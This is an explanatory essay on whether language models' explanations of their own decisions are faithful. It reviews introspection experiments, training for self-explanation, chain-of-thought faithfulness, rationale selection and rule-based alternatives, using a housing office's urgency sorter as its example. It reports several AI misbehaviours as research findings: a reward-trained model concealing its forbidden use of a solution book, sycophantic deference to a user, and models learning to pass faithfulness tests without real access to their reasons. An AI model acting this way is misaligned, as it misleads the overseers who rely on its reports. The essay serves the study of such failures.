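The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The model couldn't look back at its choices, and it couldn't infer the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, without the fine-tuning, correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

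A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a good deal is missing or wrong. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and say the training also improved reports on preferences the models had without any fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

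The result is encouraging for the housing office, but it concerns general tendencies. A model might have stored a description such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" during fine-tuning and retrieved it later, without observing any decision. Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with acknowledging this possibility. A sorter with the same ability might correctly report that it gives a lot of weight to failed visits. That would be a valuable global explanation, but it would not establish which factor was decisive for this tenant's message.

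Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied internal computation more directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, training models to describe internal features and causal structure. They found that a model explained its own internals better than another model explained them. Atkinson and colleagues add that training a model to explain itself took considerably less data than training it to explain a different model. Singh and colleagues are not convinced that this is introspection. They argue that a model should be expected to have an advantage because it already computes with its own numerical representations, while another model must first learn to translate them.

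The objection seems right, but a copy of the sorter may still be the most efficient tool for describing the sorter. However, Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that in two of the three tasks the researchers feed the internal states back in as inputs, which makes the trained model something like an activation oracle. The officer doesn't supply any internal states when typing "why?".

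### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey changed a model's internal state and tested whether the model could detect the change. To get a pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, confirmed the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

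Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing Anthropic models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

The model still failed in four out of five trials, and some failures resemble bad explanations, because the injected concept influenced an answer that denied its presence. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The warning about injected thoughts, which an officer asking "why?" would not give, also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

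Another experiment is closer to the question of why a model said something. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. The second report was false, because Lindsey had written the word in both cases. A report can therefore depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about what caused the output.

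Singh and colleagues question what the models detect in the first type of trial. An injected concept makes the model's state unusual, so a model that only detected something odd would give the same answers. They added trials in which they injected nothing but included a statement just before the question that the model was obsessed with some concept. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rather than Claude, because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations. Both models reproduced Lindsey's basic result but often reported the added statements as injected thoughts. With "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

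Confusing a disturbance to its internal states with a change to its prompt doesn't prove that a model has no access to those states. The prompt changes them too, and Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine internal monitor might not detect the source of a disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), whom they cite, object that models detect a disturbance but often name the wrong concept, falling back on common words. This objection is more damaging for explanations. But Lindsey's test required naming the concept, so Claude, at least, sometimes identified it correctly.

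In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that a model can't solve with only a vague sense that something is odd. They listed ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or none, and had the model name the affected position with its first token. Guessing randomly among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The averages below cover six ways of labelling the positions.

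| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Results varied a lot around these averages. With digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the figures would probably be lower for concepts in general.

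The researchers then traced what produces the report. In each model, sets of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influence whether it reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the model most often named that word's position. When they restored the middle-layer heads to their undisturbed values, the model mostly stopped reporting changes, even if the later heads still carried the location. A report about an internal event can therefore have an identifiable internal cause, but the event here was an artificial disturbance, and the model reported only where it occurred.

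### Whether the decision and the report share structure

Atkinson and colleagues asked whether engineers could recognise a grounded report without understanding it. Using Plunkett and colleagues' characters, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. They never trained it to describe its preferences. The model learned to make the intended choices long before it could report on them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preference weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its actual choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

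In the later version, the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it is available early enough. An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40.

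If a report draws on the same information as the decision, the same weights should matter for both. To test this, they took the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one with accurate reports and one without, and trained a small further adapter on each for a single new character. They repeated this for 32 characters. For each adapter, they used integrated gradients to score how much every part contributed to the decision, and again to the report. If **a** and **b** are the two lists of scores, their similarity is

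$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the decision. If the scores for the report are 3, 1 and 1, the similarity is 0.95. If they are 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is 0.06, because the report depends mainly on a part that the decision didn't use.

The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. Recovering the same share of the adapter's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate models. This is causal evidence, obtained without reading the reports, that decision and report depend on shared parts.

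However, the two groups' scores overlap, so the similarity can't establish whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues say that high similarity is sufficient evidence of a faithful report, while low similarity is only weak evidence against it. A model with a low score but correct reports might be what they call a "correct confabulator", which reaches the truth through a process unconnected to its decision.

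Every accurate model in the comparison was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so the similarity may partly reflect the later version's longer training. A supplementary test avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version. Similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197 in that test, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

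The method also needs a small set of weights that contains little besides the preference in question. An ordinary sorter uses the same weights to process the message for both the label and the explanation, so the two tasks would share much of their structure even if the stated reason were false. But if an office had tuned its sorter on old mail with an adapter, its engineers could check whether the parts that make "urgent" more likely after a failed visit also contribute to the explanation. They would still need examples of true and false explanations from the same sorter to know what counts as a high score.

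### Whether people do any better

The housing officer might be no more reliable about her own reasons. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know* for the finding that people often confabulate, sincerely giving explanations that aren't true. People also sometimes judge how well they have memorised something by how familiar it feels. However, Plunkett and colleagues point to evidence that people sometimes explain their decisions accurately. If an office accepts an officer's word for why she marked a message urgent, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

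Imperfect introspection alone is indeed no reason to prefer the officer to the sorter, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to accept the sorter's explanations. The explanation an office accepts from an officer is mostly a justification, which she can defend and is responsible for. If the office suspected her of favouring some tenants, it would compare how she had treated similar cases rather than settle the matter by asking her. So even for people, the sensible way to establish the causes of a decision is to test for them.

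Colleagues can also fill in some of an officer's reasons from their own experience, since they too react to a cold baby. That experience gives them no reason to guess that a sorter reacts to contractors' visits. Better evidence is also easier to get from a sorter, because the office can run it a hundred times on the same message with one fact changed, whereas an officer remembers the first version. Singh and colleagues add that researchers can observe all of a language model's internal computations, which they can't do with people.

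### From noticing a state to explaining a decision

Suppose the sorter could reliably report what it represented while reading the tenant's message. It answers, "I was processing a cold baby, broken heating and a failed visit." Engineers confirm that all three were present in its activations and that the report changes when they remove one. The report meets the first three criteria, but it would still mislead the officer if it came from the sorter that reacts to failed visits, because that sorter represents the baby too, but the baby doesn't affect its label.

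Explaining the label also requires knowing how much each state contributed to "urgent" rather than "routine". An ordinary run of the model computes the two scores once, but not what they would have been without the failed visit, so there may be no internal state on which to base an accurate report of each contribution. The sorter might get the answer by simulating itself on an edited message or by using a stored description of its habits, but either method could be wrong about this case.

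Training can add to what a model reports about itself. Geiping trains models to answer checkable questions about their own internals, such as which of up to 256 specialised sub-networks in a layer ranked highest for a given word. He distinguishes this ability from introspection and compares it to the human sense of where one's limbs are. A sorter with this training might correctly report which sub-network had processed "baby", but that would not help the tenant understand its decision.

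The comparison by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to testing privileged access for ordinary explanations. It found that a model's own explanations were only slightly more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's. The office can run a stricter comparison using messages whose deciding fact it has already identified by editing, some decided by the failed visit and others by a different fact. It would ask the sorter which fact decided each label, and give a second model the same messages, labels and question. If the sorter did no better than the second model, its answers would provide no evidence that it has access to its own reasons.

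## Training or building systems to explain themselves

Suppose the sorter fails these tests. It keeps citing the baby when the failed visit decided the label, and its answers are no better than a second model's. The office can have developers train it to explain itself better, or replace it with a system that cannot reach a label without producing the explanation.

### Where the training signal comes from

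Human-written reasons, such as those in e-SNLI, are poor material for training a system to explain itself, because an explanation that is true of one model can be false of another that gives the same label. Developers therefore have to base the training on the model's own behaviour, usually by turning the editing tests into training data.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an older open model, to explain themselves. They blacked out each word of a text in turn to get its leave-one-out score, then used the highest-scoring word to create three styles of explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the first style names "hate", the second repeats the sentence with "hate" blacked out, and the third replaces it with "love" to reverse the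 label. They trained the models on 50,000 such examples at a time, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve their other skills.

To score an explanation, they edited the text as it suggested and checked in a separate session whether the label changed. These are the shares that passed for the larger model, before and after training:

| Task | Naming the word | Blacking it out | Replacing it |
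|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Sentence pairs | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| News topics | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the share rose in 15 of 18 combinations. Most explanations still failed, partly because a single word often isn't enough to change a label. Even the constructed examples for the sentiment task passed only 30% to 44% of the time. Training on correct labels instead of explanations mostly made little difference or lowered the scores, so extra practice at the task doesn't account for the gains.

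Training a model to name words in short posts also made it better at naming them in sentence pairs (by 7 points) and news (by 4 points), and at the other two styles of explanation for posts. Gains from training on those two styles transferred poorly to new tasks.

Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but in their own figures, accuracy on news topics seems to have fallen from 75% to 53% in the smaller model and from 82% to 60% in the larger one after training to name words. Accuracy on sentiment rose. A housing office would be unlikely to accept that trade-off. Training can also change the decisions themselves, so the office would have to measure the sorter's error rate again before using it.

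### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They inserted a word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer and was rewarded for mentioning an insertion that had changed it, or for leaving out one that hadn't. Half the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model could not gain much by always or never mentioning them.

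They measured the result as a correlation between influence and mention. If *a* insertions were influential and mentioned, *b* influential but not mentioned, *c* mentioned without being influential, and *d* neither, it is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose the office tests 100 insertions, half of them influential, and the sorter mentions 40 of the influential ones and 10 of the others. The correlation is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500, or 0.6, and the sorter was right 80 times out of 100.

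For random words, the trained models reached 0.54 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.40 (Qwen3-8B). For hints they reached 0.66 and 0.61, from close to zero. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this about as well, but their ordinary explanations still failed to mention the influential insertions. (The paper gives identical scores for hints after both kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake.)

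The models did well on new sets of questions, with correlations of up to 0.69, but not on new kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints, and training on hints did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Both models also gave shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a wrong mention, but they give an officer less to read.

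Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the training affected accuracy on the questions. They also took their labels of influence from the model before training. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards those labels, in which case the explanations improved less than the scores indicate.

Larger models can gain more from training to explain themselves. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models with up to 235 billion parameters to write reasoning traces that let another model predict their answers. The second model reads the first model's trace for a question with a planted cue, then predicts the first model's answer to the same question without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model can try up to ten times to rewrite its trace so that the prediction is correct.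 Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

On sentence pairs, the share of cue-driven answers that the reader could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy on the tasks usually fell by only 1 or 2 points. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the trace described the act as minor and the model answered no. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see this in the trace, which described the act as inconsiderate, stated that the answer would normally be yes, and continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

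The gain was much smaller for ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. Predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets this was because the answers had become easier to predict. Training on planted cues didn't help with ordinary changes, or vice versa. Training on planted cues also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On these, a score combining detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts suspect that negation is the difficulty, which would be a problem for a sorter that reads "he didn't fix it".

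### Learning to pass the test

A model could earn these rewards without any access to its own reasons. It might learn that remarks about a teacher's opinion tend to change answers, especially to hard questions, and mention them in those cases. Another model could learn the same pattern by observing the first model's answers. Testing on new questions with the same kind of hint can't rule this out, and we would expect the weak transfer between kinds of insertion if the models had learned such patterns. Llama's 0.18 is slight evidence that it had also learned something more general.

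Researchers can also train a model on one test of faithfulness and see whether it improves on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models and six measures of faithfulness. Four of the measures alter the reasoning trace through cuts, inserted mistakes, rewording or filler. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic puzzles. But training on inserted mistakes worsened the score for rewording in 8 of 12 cases.

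Some conflict is expected, because the rewording test rewards the opposite behaviour to the other three tests. But the gains should have been more consistent if the training had improved one general ability to report reasons. A different measure makes the model forget the knowledge behind a step and checks whether its answer changes. Training on this measure carried over better, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 6% to 8% on the science questions and barely changed on the puzzles, so training for faithfulness does not have to make a model less accurate.

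Training on what readers like can make explanations less faithful. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a model maths problems and a book that contained the solutions, which they told it not to use. A second model, trained to score responses as people would, then picked the best of 16 responses. This raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy was about 15 points lower when the solution was missing, so many answers did depend on it. The scoring model was given only the text, and it scored correct answers higher when they didn't disclose breaking the rule. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by running each question again without the solution and telling the scoring model whether the answer had changed.

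A housing office could make the same mistake if it trained its sorter on officers' ratings, because the officers would rate the paragraph about the cold baby above a true one about failed visits.

If a vendor claims to have trained its sorter to explain itself, the office should keep at least one kind of test secret from the vendor. It could also have the sorter tuned to react to something new, such as messages sent at night, without further training on explanations. If the explanations begin to mention the hour, they depend on more than a fixed list of likely reasons. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the tuning may just have damaged the sorter's ability to explain. Training on internal states, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, needs similar checks.

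### What SHRDLU and MYCIN could answer

Early programs needed no training to explain themselves. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 1971, moved toy blocks around a simulated table in response to typed English commands. To put one block on top of another, it might first have to clear a space, and to clear the space it might have to pick up a pyramid. It recorded each goal together with the goal it served. If the user asked why it had picked up the pyramid, the program looked up the goal this served and put it into words. The user could keep asking "why?" until the program answered that it was carrying out the user's command.

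MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules linking findings to conclusions, and it worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts it needed. When it asked a doctor for a fact, the doctor could type WHY, and it printed the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion it had already reached.

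These explanations were faithful because both programs used the recorded goals and rules to reach their decisions. They were readable because people had written those goals and rules in terms people use. A language model's activations are an equally exact record, but nobody chose what each number stands for.

The explanations could only contain what the programmers had put in. In a well-known example from 1983, William Clancey pointed out that a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours developing teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule and print it, but it couldn't explain why the rule was sound. A rule that gives priority to homes with infants would have the same gap, because a system can apply it without storing the fact that cold harms infants.

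Neither approach extended to open language. SHRDLU had a complete description of the few objects on its table, and MYCIN avoided most of the difficulty by asking fixed questions that took short answers. A tenant can mention anything, and even to understand "heating man", a reader has to work out that he repairs heating rather than sells it. Programmers would have to write rules for a vast number of such cases, and each new rule could conflict with old ones.

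### Selecting the words first

Later researchers tried to keep the learned model but make it base its decision on something people can read. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the system in two. The first part reads the whole text and selects a few words, and the second makes the prediction from those words alone. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

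Nobody tells the system which words are right. Developers train the two parts together to minimise

$$\lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

Here *z* marks each word of the text *x* as selected (1) or not (0), *enc* is the second part's prediction and *y* is the correct rating. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises selecting many words, and the third favours unbroken phrases. When the system selected 14% of the words for appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the predictions were about as good as those from the full text, although the system mostly used no more than 30% of it.

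The second part can't use a word it doesn't receive, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the first part reads the whole message and can pass on a decision through its choice of words. Suppose it always selects the first word of a message for "emergency", the second for "urgent" and the third for "routine". The second part only has to learn this code. For the tenant's message, the explanation would be the single word "heating", which looks sensible but doesn't show why the message is urgent.

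Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that training can produce such codes. A system of this design recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy even though the second part received only one pixel. They also proved that, if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution under this kind of training selects at most one feature. A second proof shows that the explanation can omit facts that only determine which other facts matter. For example, the first part might select the clause about broken heating in January and ignore it in July. The month would then be decisive but never appear in the explanation.

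They check for this by training a separate model on random selections of words, so that it can't learn the code, and testing whether it can predict the label from the words in the explanation. The word "heating" alone would give it little help.

The problem has persisted with newer models. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the system selected only a full stop from a beer review. They also selected 10% of each text at random and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a predictor trained on full texts scored about 58% on the same fragments. This is weaker evidence than the single pixel, because the 95% did not carry over to new texts and the predictor may have memorised the fragments. To address the problem, they train a third component to find meaningless words that sway the predictor,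 then train the predictor to ignore them. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also treats meaningless selections as an open problem for systems built on language models.

### Deciding through named concepts

A selection of words also can't include "the heating is broken" if the tenant said it indirectly. A concept bottleneck model can, because it first scores each of a list of named concepts, then computes the label from those scores alone, often by simple addition. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the design in 2020 with images, such as X-rays of arthritic knees.

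For the housing office, with illustrative weights, the gap between "urgent" and "routine" might be

$$1.5 \times \text{heating broken} + 1.0 \times \text{infant} + 0.5 \times \text{winter} - 1.0$$

If all three concepts have a score of 1, the gap is 2.0, which gives "urgent" a probability of 0.88. If the officer knows that the baby has moved out, she can set that concept to 0, which lowers the probability to 0.73. Each concept has an exactly known effect on the label.

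*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, published in 2025, applies the design to language models. It reports accuracy on text classification that is competitive with ordinary models and sometimes better. A housing office might lose more accuracy, because a fixed list of concepts can't cover everything a tenant may write. For example, the system would mark "Mum's oxygen machine keeps tripping the fuse" as routine because the message doesn't involve heating, infants or winter.

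A concept's score can also encode information about something else. If scores are decimals, the model might give "infant" 0.93 after a failed visit and 0.71 otherwise, so the visit would affect the final sum without appearing in the explanation. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 largely prevents this but may reduce accuracy. Even then, the explanation doesn't show how the model decided that the heating was broken.

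### Translating the message and running a program

Translation into logic or code goes further. A language model turns the message into formal statements, and a separate program works out the answer. For the tenant's message, the model might write the first two lines below. The office's records supply the third, and staff have written the rules:

```
heating_works(flat, no).
lives_in(infant, flat).
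month(january).

cold_month :- month(january).
urgent(H) :- heating_works(H, no), lives_in(infant, H), cold_month.
```

The last line means that home H is urgent if its heating doesn't work, an infant lives there and it is a cold month. (A real version would list the other cold months.) The program finds that all three conditions hold and returns "urgent". Like MYCIN, it can print the rule and the facts it used, so this part of the explanation is faithful by construction. If someone changes "no" to "yes", the program no longer returns "urgent".

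The step from "he didn't fix it" to `heating_works(flat, no)` remains unexplained because the language model still makes that inference in its activations. If the model had learned to write that line only after failed repair visits, it might omit it for "Our heating has been off since Sunday and the baby is cold". The program would then correctly report that it found no broken heating, and the neighbour would get a valid derivation that lacked the relevant fact. The model could also choose a label first and then write whichever facts produce it.

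The unexplained step is at least smaller. An officer can check "the heating doesn't work" against the message in a few seconds, correct it and run the program again, which would be much harder to do with a probability of 0.88. She can also test whether the translation depends on the wrong things, for example by making the tenant's tone angrier and seeing whether the translated facts change. But if the model also writes the rules, she loses some of this advantage, because the rules draw on the model's stored knowledge, which she can check only against her own judgement.

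This design need not reduce accuracy on problems with a clear formal structure. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Qing Lyu and colleagues had models translate questions into code or planning languages and ran the result in a separate solver. This method was more accurate than an ordinary reasoning trace on nine of ten benchmarks. They too acknowledge that the translation step remains opaque. Tenants' letters are less orderly than maths problems, and a message that doesn't fit the available statements can be mistranslated or leave the program without an answer. The office would need to send such messages to a person.

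Cheah and colleagues describe FLARE, a variant in which the language model writes a logic program and then simulates running it. This is more flexible, but the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the program. Comparing the simulation with a real run can still reveal invented facts and faulty reasoning.

### Writing the knowledge down

Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg also want to make the translation step explicit. *Linguistics for the Age of AI* (2021) describes language agents that convert a sentence into a written representation of its meaning. They use a lexicon, which lists the senses of words, and an ontology, which describes kinds of things in the world and how they are related. For the heating message, an agent would record which sense of "fix" it had chosen, what "it" referred to and which entry connected infants with harm from cold. An engineer could inspect each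 choice and correct the entry that caused a wrong one.

This approach comes closest to combining deep understanding with a faithful explanation, since the record includes the linguistic context, the situation and the unstated fact. The objection is that people have to write and maintain an enormous amount of knowledge, which is what stopped earlier programs. McShane and Nirenburg reply that the work is finite, that agents can learn new entries by reading, and that developers abandoned the approach before giving it a fair trial. Their more recent work combines it with machine learning. For example, a language model could draft an entry recording that infants lose heat quickly. Nobody would know how the model had produced the draft, but a person could approve the entry before any agent used it.

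It is still uncertain whether this can work for ordinary mail. An agent that handles carefully analysed examples may fail on a hurried message with three spelling mistakes, which current language models handle well. The approach might suit an office that receives a narrow range of messages and has a strong need to defend each decision.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building readable systems in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool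 used in American courts. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

Her first argument applies to explanations meant to replace the whole model. The statement "without the failed visit, this message would have been routine" doesn't reproduce the sorter, but it can be entirely true, and the office can test it. The argument is stronger against general claims such as "the system gives priority to homes with infants".

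The second argument rests mainly on data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age. A tenant's message has no column for "heating broken", and the best tool for extracting that information is currently a language model. The readable rules would then depend on an opaque model, as in the translation design. Defenders of opaque systems can add that if the language model alone misses fewer babies in cold homes, insisting on readable rules would harm the people the rules are meant to protect.

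It still makes sense for the office to follow Rudin's proposal and build the rule-based version first, with a language model supplying the facts, then compare its errors with those of the ordinary sorter on the same messages. If the two perform equally well, the rule-based version is the better choice, because the office can show the neighbour which fact was wrong and run his message again with the correct one.
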